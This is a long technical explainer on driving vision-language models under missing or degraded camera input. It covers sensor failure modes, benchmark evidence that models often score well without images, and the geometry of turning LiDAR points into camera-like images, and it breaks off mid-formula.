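# Generated sensor data as a substitute for missing or degraded sensors in driving vision-language models

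## What driving vision-language models are and how their sensors fail

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. In driving, it describes a traffic scene, answers questions about it or recommends a manoeuvre. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to also output driving actions, usually a planned path for the next few seconds. The term "driving model" covers both.

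Most driving models rely on cameras to perceive the road, and cameras need light, a clean lens and a working cable. Many automated cars also carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and works about as well at night as in daylight. Some engineers have therefore tried to generate the missing camera image from LiDAR measurements and give the model that image instead. How well this can work depends on how the model processes images and what has gone wrong with the camera.

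### From pixels to a planned path

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it represents as lists of numbers. To put images in the same form, a network called a vision encoder cuts each image into square patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers before the language model processes them. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025), a paper on a driving VLA, gives the example of a 448 by 280 image with 14-pixel patches. That makes 32 columns and 20 rows, or 640 patches, which the encoder condenses to 160 tokens. Six cameras with four recent frames each would come to 3,840 tokens, and large token counts are one of the main obstacles to running these models in real time.

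The image tokens and text tokens then go into the language model as one sequence, and the model predicts its answer one token at a time, basing each prediction on all the tokens before it. The image tokens do not show which camera or moment they came from, so *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (Qwen Team, 2026) puts text labels before each image, such as "frame: 0" and a tag for the front view.

Nothing in this pathway checks where an image came from. A black frame produces as many tokens as a sunny one, and the model answers either way. This makes a failed camera dangerous, but it also means a generated image can go in through the same input as a real one.

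A VLA adds an "action head" to a VLM, which turns the VLM's internal state into something a car can follow. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the whole system as $a = H(F(x))$, where x is the input, F the VLM and H the action head. Some heads write the action out as text, some compute steering or waypoints directly, some choose among candidate paths, and some refine random noise into a path. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* uses the last method. Its planner has about 1.1 billion parameters, alongside a VLM of 4 billion, and refines noise in ten steps into 50 waypoints covering five seconds. Each waypoint consists of a forward position, a sideways position and a heading. The planner also receives the car's recent path, its current motion and a navigation instruction, none of which comes from the current camera image. Other designs,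 which Hu and colleagues group as "dual-system", use the VLM only for guidance and leave the path to a separate planner. Depending on the design, a bad image can therefore lead to a wrong sentence or a wrong path.

### What each sensor measures

A camera measures the brightness and colour of incoming light at high resolution. The one on the car that recorded Boreas, a public driving dataset, produces images of 2,448 by 2,048 pixels ten times a second. These images capture lettering on signs, lane paint, brake lights and the colour of traffic signals, but they don't record distance, so software has to infer it. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* does this by predicting a set of probabilities over possible depths for every position in the image.

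LiDAR measures distance directly. The sensor sends out a laser pulse, times the echo, and halves the round trip, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object is 30 metres away. This produces a cloud of 3D points. Each point also has an intensity, which is the strength of the return and depends partly on how well the surface reflects. The Boreas LiDAR has 128 beams and a range of up to 300 metres. LiDAR emits its own light, so it works in the dark, but it cannot distinguish a red traffic light from a green one.

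Radar sends out radio waves with a wavelength of a few millimetres and measures range, speed and direction. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reports that radar copes far better with bad weather than the two optical sensors do, though reflections from walls and barriers can create "ghost" objects. Radar is also coarser than LiDAR. The Boreas radar has a horizontal resolution of 0.9 degrees, compared with 0.2 degrees for the LiDAR. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off because of their temperature. It shows a pedestrian clearly against a cold road even without lighting, but painted markings at the same temperature as the asphalt may be barely visible.

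### Why the camera dominates

Driving models rely heavily on cameras, the one sensor of the four that fails in the dark, mostly because of their training data. VLMs acquired their broad knowledge of the world through images, since the web holds enormous numbers of pictures with text attached. *DepthVision* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2025) points out that consumers constantly take and share photographs but almost never produce LiDAR scans, which are expensive to collect and label.

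Plotting LiDAR points as an image for the model does not solve the problem. *Bridging the Modality Gap in Roadside LiDAR* (2026), a study of vehicle classification from roadside sensors, notes that raw projections often lack the visual detail an image encoder needs; dots on a black background resemble little in its training set. Researchers have also trained LiDAR encoders to match the output of an image encoder, but *ALOOD* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar objects with LiDAR, describes the use of VLMs with this sensor as underexplored.

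Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the same split in an industry system. One encoder fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data for fast reactions, while a driving VLM uses camera data to interpret unusual situations, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's research model EMMA did not use LiDAR either. If a camera went dark in an arrangement like Waymo's, the VLM would be worse at interpreting unusual scenes, but the fusion encoder would still have LiDAR and radar. A research VLA that drives from cameras alone would lose nearly all its input from the same fault.

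### Missing, degraded and wrong

Sensors can fail in many ways, and Possenti and colleagues wrote 94 routines to simulate faults in cameras, LiDAR and radar. When replacing an image, what the model receives matters more than the physical cause of the fault.

The simplest failure is a missing stream. For example, water gets into the camera housing and shorts the electronics, and the picture goes black or stops arriving. A substitute may then help, be useless or mislead the model, but there is no good image for it to spoil.

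A stream degraded by darkness, low sun, fog or mud on the lens still carries some information. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tests driving models under such conditions by artificially damaging clean images. It adds a bright spot with a radius of 150 to 300 pixels to imitate glare, overlays a patchy haze of 40 to 80 per cent opacity to imitate fog, or blurs two to four elliptical areas to imitate a dirty lens. The location of the damage matters as much as the amount. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (2026) assigns every pixel a corruption value between 0 and 1 and takes the average as the severity. By this measure, mud that completely hides a fifth of the frame and a uniform veil of strength 0.2 both score 20 per cent, but the mud leaves four fifths of the image intact, which replacing the whole frame would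 discard.

Some of these conditions also degrade the sensor meant to replace the camera. Darkness affects only the camera, but fog also scatters laser light. In the fog model that Possenti and colleagues use, the strength of a LiDAR return falls as $e^{-2\sigma r}$, where r is the distance and σ is the density of the fog, with visibility equal to 3.912/σ. For an object at half the visibility distance, 2 per cent of the signal remains. This figure is a rough guide, because they use the formula to grade severity, not to predict LiDAR range. Wet asphalt and dark, absorbent surfaces can also prevent the pulse from returning. The best case for generating a camera image from LiDAR is therefore a dark, clear night, which is why researchers test there first.

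A frozen camera keeps sending its last good frame, which is sharp and well lit but out of date. The best controlled comparison of this failure with a blackout comes from robot arms. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a VLA with one of its two cameras either blacked out or frozen. Blackout could change the arm's movements at once. When the wrist camera froze, the commands at first stayed almost identical to those of a healthy run, with a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated) of 0.99 to 1.00 over the first 20 steps, or about one second. By steps 50 to 79, the similarity had dropped to roughly zero.

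When the wrist camera was faulty from the start, one of the two models exceeded a joint's speed limit in 3.3 per cent of simulated episodes under blackout and in 82 per cent under freezing. Trials on a real arm, ten per condition, confirmed that a frozen scene camera reduced successes more than a black one, though they did not consistently reproduce the extreme joint positions. These figures come from robot arms and should not be applied to cars, but the mechanism is probably the same. The scene changes while the image does not, and the commands look sensible just long enough to be trusted. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in the first second of a freeze.

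A shifted sensor is a less obvious fault. Driving models that combine sensors depend on sensor alignment, which means knowing each sensor's position and optics so that software can match LiDAR points to camera pixels. A knock or months of vibration can turn a camera by one degree, which produces an offset of 87 centimetres at 50 metres, about half the width of a car. Possenti and colleagues warn that in such cases "each sensor still appears healthy", and that giving more weight to one sensor does not remove the offset. They suggest checking timestamps for stale frames and comparing sensors to detect misalignment. A brightness test, the obvious way to notice a dark camera, would catch neither stale frames nor misalignment. Misalignment also makes generated sensor data less reliable, since an image generated from misplaced LiDAR points shows a convincing car in the wrong place.

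The boundaries between the cases are not firm, because one kind of software failure can cause missing data in one sensor and wrong data in another. In the same toolkit, when a sensor's driver software crashes, the LiDAR produces an empty point cloud, while the camera repeats its last frame.

### Drawing what the camera cannot record

When a car with its lights off is close ahead on a motorway at night, that part of the road can appear black in the camera image. LiDAR can still detect the car because laser pulses bounce off its rear and return as a cluster of points. A translator, a network that turns one sensor's data into the form of another's, can use those points to generate something like a daytime photograph with a car in it. Kirchner and colleagues staged this scene in a simulator, and an ordinary VLM that received the generated picture recommended braking. One staged scene shows that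 this can happen, but gives little evidence of how often. The car's position and outline in the picture came from the LiDAR, while the translator filled in colour and texture from what it had learned in training.

The VLM in that example was frozen, meaning that engineers used the trained model without changing its weights (the term is unrelated to a frozen frame). The main appeal of this approach is that the translator does all the adapting, so engineers can give the same generated picture to one VLM today and a better one next year.

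Generating sensor data has four main alternatives. Engineers can retrain the driving model with the second sensor as an additional input. They can reuse frames from a second ago, which may show what a patch of mud now hides. They can restore the damaged image itself by brightening it or removing haze. The car can also slow down or stop, which requires no image, although stopping in a live lane is risky.

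Retraining is the most direct of these, but according to the *Qwen-Drive-1.0* paper, models tend to lose general knowledge under heavy driving-specific training, and that knowledge is the reason for using a VLM. A second sensor may not make up for the loss of the first either. *AppleVLM* (2026), a driving VLM that takes both images and LiDAR, reached a driving score of 59.2 with both, 33.6 without LiDAR and 29.8 without images. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for infractions.

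Comparing these remedies requires measuring confidence calibration as well as accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Mammen and colleagues measure the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For one VLM on one set of driving questions, glare widened that gap from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. Calibration matters because the rest of the system can switch to a fallback when the model reports low confidence, but has no reason to intervene when a wrong answer comes with high confidence. A clean-looking generated image could plausibly make such confident errors more likely.

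Many tests are open-loop, meaning the model receives recorded images and researchers compare its answer or path with a reference, so a mistake doesn't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next, and a small steering error can grow or correct itself. The frozen wrist camera shows why this matters, because a check of the first second alone would have found almost nothing wrong. Kirchner and colleagues built a closed loop around a real car on a test bench. A simulator supplied the sensor data, the car's computer sent back driving commands, and the car's measured movement updated the simulated scene. For that test, they gave the generated images to a conventional object detector and a simple speed controller, and did not include a language model.

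## How driving models answer when the camera view is poor or absent

A generated image can help a driving model only if the model uses the real image. Driving tests mostly show that models do, but question-answering tests often don't. Several VLMs have answered questions about as well with a black image as with a clear photograph of the road. Most of the evidence on damaged camera images comes from question-answering tests, where a model could score well with a generated image that contributes nothing.

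### Good scores on a black image

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called DriveBench to test how 12 VLMs answer questions when camera views are damaged or missing. The benchmark uses 200 moments from DriveLM, a collection of questions about scenes in nuScenes, a public set of drives in Boston and Singapore. Each moment has six camera views, and each view has a clean version and 15 damaged ones that imitate problems such as darkness, fog, a splash of water, a crashed camera and heavy video compression, for a total of 19,200 images. In a seventeenth setting, the models received the question without any visual information. Of the 20,498 question-answer pairs, 1,261 are ordinary driving questions and the rest mention the damage or ask about it.

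A separate language model graded the answers from 0 to 100. For planning questions, such as what the car should do next, GPT-4o averaged 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with damaged ones and 73.2 with no images. People who answered a sample of the multiple-choice questions did much worse on the damaged images, so mild damage does not explain why GPT-4o's score barely fell.

Multiple-choice accuracy is easier to interpret, since no grader comes between the answer and the score. One set of 200 questions gives the position of a road user and offers three options: going ahead, turning left or turning right. Guessing gets about 33 per cent. Xie and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

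| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o's half-point gain amounts to a single question. The top four rows are alarming, but the bottom three don't fit the conclusion that all VLMs ignore images. The larger Qwen2-VL lost 36.5 points and scored below chance, which suggests that it often declined to pick any option. Declining to answer is better behaviour for a car with a dead camera, even though it lowers the score.

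A model can get 59 per cent without seeing any images because the questions contain useful clues. A typical question names the camera and gives the object's pixel coordinates, and an object near the middle of the front view is most likely a vehicle driving in the same direction. One no-image answer followed this reasoning, from the coordinates to "probably a vehicle" to "going ahead". Guesses based on the text are often right about traffic in general, but they can't detect when a particular car is turning left.

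### Skewed answers and generous graders

A model can score well by guessing because most traffic does the same thing most of the time. In the source data for DriveBench, about 78.6 per cent of the answers about the car's own next movement were "going ahead", so a model that always gave that answer would be right about 78.6 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues resampled the data to even this out, but only partly succeeded. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" to every perception question and still scored 50 per cent, so half of the correct answers in the resampled data must have been "going ahead".

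Training on skewed data makes the habit worse, because memorising the most common answer is an easy way to reduce training error. A VLM fine-tuned on DriveLM scored 68.7 on planning questions with clean images and 65.2 with no images. BDD-X, an older collection of driving explanations, is also skewed, as most of its actions are stopping or going ahead.

Open-ended questions don't solve this problem, because the grader can also score wrong answers highly. In one example from Xie and colleagues, the question was which objects the car should notice first and what it should do about each. With the images, a model described a parked SUV, a van and a car, and scored 58. Without them, it invented a white car, a black car and a building, and scored 81. Because the grader, GPT-3.5-turbo, had never seen the scene, it rewarded fluent and plausible text, and it praised the invented answer for identifying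 the objects accurately.

*DriveAction* (2025), a later benchmark of driving decisions, has much the same weakness. GPT-4o chose the right action 88.8 per cent of the time with both the image and supporting language information, 86.5 per cent without the image, and 81.0 per cent with neither. Across models, removing the image lowered accuracy by 3.3 per cent on average. Replacing a missing image with a generated one could therefore improve accuracy very little on these questions.

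Missing sensor input harms actual driving much more. In the *AppleVLM* ablation, the driving score fell from 59.2 to 2.6 when the model received only language input, and the car completed 3.2 per cent of its route. The penalty factor for infractions was misleadingly better in this run (0.80) than in a separate run without camera images (0.57), presumably because a car that hardly moves has few chances to hit anything.

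### Models that notice damage only when asked

A guess would be less dangerous if the model labeled it as one. Xie and colleagues tested whether the VLMs could detect the damage. In one of two tests, they mentioned the damage in the question, for instance by asking about important objects "in the snowy day". GPT-4o's accuracy on dark images then fell by 13 points, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by roughly 20 points on average over all types of damage. The lower scores partly reflect more honest answers, because models began to reply that they couldn't tell from the image what the object was doing.

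Second, they asked the models outright what was wrong with the image. The smaller Qwen2-VL picked the correct weather or lighting condition 76.7 per cent of the time. LLaVA-1.5, which had answered "going ahead" to everything, identified motion blur in about 80 per cent of cases. So the models can often detect the damage, but it has little effect on their ordinary answers unless the prompt mentions it.

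The same researchers applied this ability by having a VLM name the type of damage and then choose a matching image-restoration network. This raised the score of a camera-based 3D object detector (a conventional vision model, without language) from 30.6 to 35.4 out of 100, compared with 51.7 on clean images.

A VLM that recognises camera damage may still answer other questions about the scene poorly, though, so an engineer who tests only whether it can recognise a dirty lens will learn very little about how it drives with one. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used DriveBench-style questions. In the final phase, the winning team's system named the damage correctly every time, yet its overall score was 60.4. It got 53.1 per cent of the multiple-choice perception questions right, well below the 78.6 per cent of the organisers' baseline,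 and won because of its scores on the other question types.

Clear images can also lack the evidence a model needs. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) pairs each of 20,151 questions about nuScenes scenes with two sets of views, all free of blur and noise. One set contains what the model needs to answer. The other leaves out something essential, such as the earlier frames that would show whether a car is moving, so the model should abstain.

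The five VLMs tested still answered in 30 to 71 per cent of the cases where they should have abstained. Qwen3-VL-8B did especially badly on questions about motion. It answered 83 per cent of them correctly when it had sufficient views, but it both answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it on only 1 per cent. It found all the relevant objects in 52 per cent of these questions, so locating them was not the difficulty.

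Fine-tuning on matched pairs largely stopped the models from answering without sufficient evidence. Afterwards, Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 1.7 per cent of cases and Gemma-4-12B in 0.4 per cent. Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 55 to 84 per cent for Qwen. The training and test questions covered the same six kinds of reasoning, so the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of missing evidence. The training may also work badly with generated images, because a model that has learned to abstain when a view is missing will get a complete, clean-looking view from the translator. That view may not show which parts the LiDAR never measured.

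### Recent models under glare, fog and blur

The VLMs in DriveBench date from 2024 or earlier. Mammen and colleagues tested five newer ones, none with more than 10 billion parameters, because a car has limited computing power and must respond quickly. Three are general-purpose (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B), one is a VLM for answering driving questions (DriveFusionQA-4B), and one is NVIDIA's driving VLA, Alpamayo-1.5-10B, which can also answer questions. They tested the models with glare, fog, a partly covered lens, and horizontal motion blur 15 to 34 pixels long.

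The four question sets differ a lot. DrivingVQA comes from French driving theory tests and has two to four options per question. NuScenes-QA-mini has open questions about which objects are present, how many there are and where they are. STRIDE-QA Bench requires numerical answers, and a distance counts as correct if it is within 25 per cent of the true value. Open Spatial Reasoning covers 3D layout from a single image but has only 50 questions, so each one accounts for two percentage points of the score.

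Accuracy was only one of their measures. The other three concern confidence, and they can disagree with it and with each other.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the formal name for the calibration gap described earlier. The evaluator groups answers by stated confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

where group b contains $n_b$ of the n answers. The Brier score is the mean of $(p - y)^2$, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer ranks as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss gets 50 per cent and perfect separation 100. Mammen and colleagues base it on an uncertainty score that also takes into account how much the important image regions contributed to the answer.

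AUROC matters most for a fallback that slows the car when the model's confidence is low, because the fallback depends on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones. A small ECE doesn't guarantee this. If a model is right half the time and its confidence is always 50 per cent, its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

On DrivingVQA, no type of image damage changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 55.8 per cent on clean images and 56.4 per cent under glare. The changes were larger on NuScenes-QA-mini. The table gives the change from clean images to glare, in per cent for accuracy and AUROC and in percentage points for ECE.

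| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 67.0 → 60.0 | 49.5 → 63.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 63.5 → 55.1 | 54.7 → 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 64.7 → 52.1 | 29.5 → 40.4 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 51.7 → 55.2 | 19.1 → 21.9 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 61.6 → 54.9 | 23.8 → 22.0 |

The most likely reason for the contrast is that theory-test questions draw on knowledge of the rules, which a bright spot on the photograph doesn't erase, while counting pedestrians requires seeing them. The same model under the same damage can therefore look robust or fragile depending on the questions used to test it.

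If Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident throughout, adding its ECE to its accuracy gives a rough average confidence of about 92 per cent on clean images and 93 per cent under glare. Its confidence did not fall, even though it lost nearly a third of its correct answers. A model that always stated 50 per cent confidence would have a Brier score of 25 on the scale that Mammen and colleagues use. All five models did worse than that on both question sets, even with clean images.

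DriveFusionQA-4B's accuracy rose slightly under every kind of damage, and its calibration error (ECE) fell. Those two measures miss the harm from glare, which lowered its AUROC from 61.6 to 54.9, so its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Alpamayo's accuracy fell, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better.

Still, these results are more encouraging than the black-image scores, and Mammen and colleagues conclude that the models make some use of damaged images. Fog, blur and a partly covered lens each lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on NuScenes-QA-mini by less than two points. For faults that mild, a substitute could improve the score only slightly and might be worse than the fairly good image it replaces.

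They also tested Visual Evidence Augmentation, which adds no sensor data but uses the model's own attention to emphasise the image regions that seem relevant. Under glare on NuScenes-QA-mini, it recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points Qwen3.5-9B had lost, but lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score by another 2.4 points. Results on the other question sets were similarly mixed.

### Real bad weather and three sensors

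Adding glare and fog digitally lets researchers compare the altered image with the clean version of the same scene, but these effects are only image filters. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses real fog, rain, sleet and snow from K-Radar, a dataset with synchronised camera, LiDAR and radar recordings. It gives VLMs the camera image along with the LiDAR and radar measurements, drawn as pictures of the scene from above. The test has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions from about 1,300 moments.

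The questions fall into three groups. The first is about whether an object is fully, partly or not at all visible to each sensor (camera, LiDAR or radar), which sensor shows it most reliably, and whether the sensors agree. The second is about positions and movements, and the third is about risk and what to do.

GPT-5 averaged 41.9 per cent on the first group, 61.0 on the second and 66.8 on the third. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.7, 88.0 and 80.2, and Alpamayo-1.5 scored 14.3, 32.6 and 66.5. Gemini's lead may be inflated, because the researchers had used it to refine the labels and questions before people checked them. But InternVL3-38B, which helped to write the questions, scored only 40.8, 47.4 and 57.9.

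Picking the most reliable sensor was the hardest task for most of the models. Qwen3-VL-32B scored highest among the models without special training, at 44.1 per cent. Gemini scored 27.7, GPT-5 19.4 and Alpamayo 8.2. Random choice would score about 33 if the options are simply the three sensors. Yan and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions of the same kind, first in normal weather and then in bad weather, and it scored 46.6. Asking a VLM whether to trust the camera or the LiDAR is therefore a poor way to decide when to switch to a generated image.

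The same models were much better at choosing a cautious action than at judging whether a particular path was safe. Alpamayo scored 99.6 per cent on the first task and 42.5 on the second, while GPT-5 scored 92.2 and 54.5. Yan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models recognise the need for caution but cannot identify what is dangerous. However, the cautious option is probably right nearly every time in a benchmark about bad weather, so the models may just be defaulting to one answer, as they did with "going ahead".

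Their claim that bad weather clearly lowers scores also looks too strong for the first group of questions. When GPT-5 rated how visible an object was, it scored 39.6 per cent in normal weather and 53.6 per cent in sleet. Gemini scored highest in fog. Visibility may be easier to rate when there is hardly any, and a higher score in sleet doesn't mean that the model sees better in it.

Adding the LiDAR and radar views to the camera image helped somewhat, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 44.4 to 48.9 per cent on the spatial questions, with smaller gains for two driving VLMs. The gain was larger on night scenes from a different dataset, where adding a plain overhead LiDAR picture raised the same unmodified model from 64.2 to 73.0 per cent. DriveLMM-o1, trained only on camera images, did not improve, scoring 71.6 per cent without the LiDAR picture and 71.4 with it. A general VLM can therefore sometimes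 get useful information out of LiDAR without a translator, and any generated image has to work better than that much simpler option.

### Errors in planned paths

A planned path is harder to bluff than a sentence, but the scores can still mislead. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, damaged nuScenes recordings in six ways and measured how far each model's planned path strayed from the one the human driver took over three seconds, and how often it would have led to a collision. They compare models by the ratio of the damaged score to the clean score, with a penalty for answers that contain no usable path:

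$$\text{MCC} = \frac{\text{collision rate, damaged}}{\text{collision rate, clean}} \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{invalid answers}}{\text{all answers}}\right)$$

OpenEMMA, a VLM-based planner, had a much lower collision ratio in the dark than UniAD, a driving network without a language model (96 per cent against 269 per cent), but it still collided more often (0.55 per cent against 0.35 per cent). As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, OpenEMMA already performed poorly on clean images, with a collision rate of 0.58 per cent, so its performance had little room to fall.

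OpenEMMA's path error was 0.95 metres on clean images and between 1.08 and 1.10 metres under all six kinds of damage. Snow and glaring brightness affect an image very differently, so such similar errors suggest that the image wasn't contributing much. The model also receives five seconds of past speed and curvature, and extending that motion gives a decent path most of the time. Relying on past motion in this way would be similar to answering a question about an image from familiar language patterns.

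Liao and colleagues also built a planner that uses LiDAR and radar along with the cameras. In the dark condition they left the LiDAR data intact, but the planner's path error still rose from 0.39 to 0.57 metres, not much better than the camera-only version's 0.65. In simulated fog, with both sensors degraded, the error was only 0.41. Evidently, intact LiDAR does not compensate for poor camera input when a planner has learned to rely on its cameras, which is one argument for supplying the LiDAR information in place of the camera input.

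### What a fair test of a substitute needs

The easiest safeguard is to run every question again without an image. On the DriveBench perception questions, a substitute that kept GPT-4o at 59 per cent would appear to restore its performance fully, but a black image would give the same score. The control also shows which models are worth testing, since the larger Qwen2-VL loses 36.5 points without an image and GPT-4o loses none.

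*HumanVQA* (2026) tested general VLMs without the image, sending only text, or a uniform grey picture to models that can't run without one. Accuracy fell from between 57 and 94 per cent with the image to between 49 and 60 per cent without it. The study then rescored each model on only the items it had missed without the image. Likewise, the informative questions for testing a generated substitute are those that a model gets right with a clean image and wrong with none. For driving, grey seems safer than black, because a model could mistake a black frame for a night scene and make a sensible guess about night driving.

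In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open-weight models answered 40 to 69 per cent of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9 per cent without it. Driving questions that models can rarely answer without the image would make a no-image control more powerful, because they would leave plenty of room to measure what a generated image adds.

The benefit of a substitute can be expressed as the share of the lost score that it recovers, $(S - D)/(C - D)$, where C is the score with clean images, D with damaged ones and S with the substitute. Qwen3.5-9B lost 12.6 points to glare on NuScenes-QA-mini, so a substitute that raised its score to 38 per cent would recover about two thirds of the loss. On DrivingVQA the same model scored slightly higher with glare than without it. This makes the denominator negative and the result meaningless, which suggests that those questions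 can't measure a remedy for glare.

The answers also need balancing, or at least separate scoring. Averaging the accuracy for "going ahead", "turn left" and "turn right" with equal weight would cut LLaVA-1.5's score from 50 per cent to 33, which is chance level for three answers. With 200 questions and accuracy near 60 per cent, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a gain of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

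Finally, the test should record confidence separately for right and wrong answers, with AUROC as well as ECE. A generated image could raise accuracy by a few points while removing the lower confidence that a murky photograph sometimes produces. A further control, specific to this method, would be to give the model a generated image from a different scene. If its accuracy and confidence hardly change, the model is responding to the image's clarity and not to what the LiDAR measured.

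## Turning LiDAR points into a camera-like image

Making a camera-like image from LiDAR takes three steps. Software projects the 3D points onto the plane of the missing camera image, fills the gaps between them (densification), and passes the result to a translator that adds colour and texture. Projection is plain geometry, densification involves some guesswork, and translation involves more. DepthVision, which Kirchner and colleagues built for use with driving VLMs, keeps each step fairly simple. Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) put much more work into the last two steps in *Cyclops*, for a small ground robot that must operate without any camera input.

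### From 3D points to pixels

A LiDAR gives each point's position relative to itself. Software rotates and shifts the points into the camera's coordinates, using the sensor alignment, so that X runs to the right, Y downwards and Z straight ahead, all in metres. Each point then belongs at the pixel

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + c_x, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + c_y$$

where u counts columns from the left and v counts rows from the top. The focal length f, measured in pixels, sets the magnification, and $(c_x, c_y)$ is the pixel straight ahead of the lens, usually near the middle of the image.

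A focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image centre at (800, 450) are roughly right for the 1,600 by 900 pixel camera in nuScenes. With these values, a point 2 metres to the right, 1 metre down and 20 metres ahead lands at u = 1000 × 2/20 + 800 = 900 and v = 1000 × 1/20 + 450 = 500. At 40 metres ahead, it would land at (850, 475), half as far from the centre because it is twice as far ahead. The software discards points behind the camera or outside the frame.

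Sometimes several points land on the same pixel because the LiDAR and camera sit in different places. A LiDAR on the roof can send a pulse over a parked car to the wall behind it, while the car hides that part of the wall from a lower camera. When points share a pixel, the software should keep the one with the smallest Z, since the camera would have recorded the nearer surface. But a wall point often lands between two rows of points on the car, where no nearer point shares its pixel. The software then keeps the wall point, and the wall appears through the car in the image.

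DepthVision keeps only a 600 by 600 pixel square around the centre of the image and shrinks it to 512 by 512. With the focal length above, the square covers about 33 degrees, or 6 metres across at a distance of 10 metres. That is wide enough to include the car ahead, but a pedestrian on a nearby kerb could be outside it.

Some other systems project the points onto a panorama, where a point's compass direction determines its column and its angle above or below the horizon determines its row. A panorama covers the whole circle but bends straight edges. *Super LiDAR Intensity for Robotic Perception* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used panoramas to recognise places and flat camera-style views to find lanes. A frozen driving model was trained on ordinary photographs, so a substitute for one of its cameras needs that camera's perspective.

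Each pixel also needs a value. DepthVision stores depth, and Cyclops stores intensity. A depth image shows the shapes of cars and buildings, but fresh lane paint barely shows up because it lies almost flush with the asphalt. In an intensity image, the paint is bright because it reflects the laser much better than the road does.

### Filling the gaps between beams

The LiDAR in nuScenes has 32 beams spread over 40 degrees, so neighbouring beams are about 1.25 degrees apart. At 50 metres, that leaves a vertical gap of 1.1 metres. A pedestrian at that distance gets one or two lines of points, and those lines are about 22 pixels apart in the image. A sensor with 128 beams over 45 degrees would put five or six lines on the same person.

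DepthVision fills the gaps by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which gives each empty pixel the depth of the closest pixel that has one. This keeps edges sharp, whereas averaging between a car at 20 metres and a wall at 60 would create a false surface at 40 metres. But it also makes shapes blocky. A pedestrian crossed by one line of points can become a band about 22 pixels high, whether they are a child or an adult. The sky returns no pulses, so its pixels take the depth of the nearest rooftop or tree, and the translator has to infer from their position that they are probably sky.

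For nuScenes, Kirchner and colleagues also merge up to three successive sweeps, using the car's measured motion to line them up. This corrects for the car's own movement but not for the movement of other road users. The LiDAR turns 20 times a second, so the first and third sweeps are 0.1 seconds apart. A vehicle crossing at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time and appears smeared in the merged image. Merging also adds very little when the car is stationary, because a spinning LiDAR then hits nearly the same lines on every turn, as Gao, Shu and colleagues point out.

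Cyclops uses a different type of LiDAR, the low-cost Livox MID-360, whose beam follows a new path on every scan. If the sensor stands still, the points gradually cover the whole scene, which gives researchers an easy way to make training data. Gao, Zhang and colleagues parked a robot for 60 seconds at a time in 20 urban settings such as gardens and plazas. They merged 500 scans into a dense intensity image and trained a network to reproduce it from a few scans taken at the same spot.

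A moving robot can't collect 500 scans of one view, so the researchers chose five. Fewer scans left too many holes, and more introduced alignment errors. To prepare the network for motion, they randomly shifted and rotated the training scans and added noise. On a robot moving roughly over uneven ground, the densified images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 25.8 to 26.8 decibels, compared with 27.2 in the main test. PSNR compares two images pixel by pixel, and each 6-decibel increase means the typical error is halved.

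Raw intensity also needs correcting, because it depends on more than the surface. Except at very short range, it follows

$$I \propto \frac{\rho \cos\alpha}{R^2}$$

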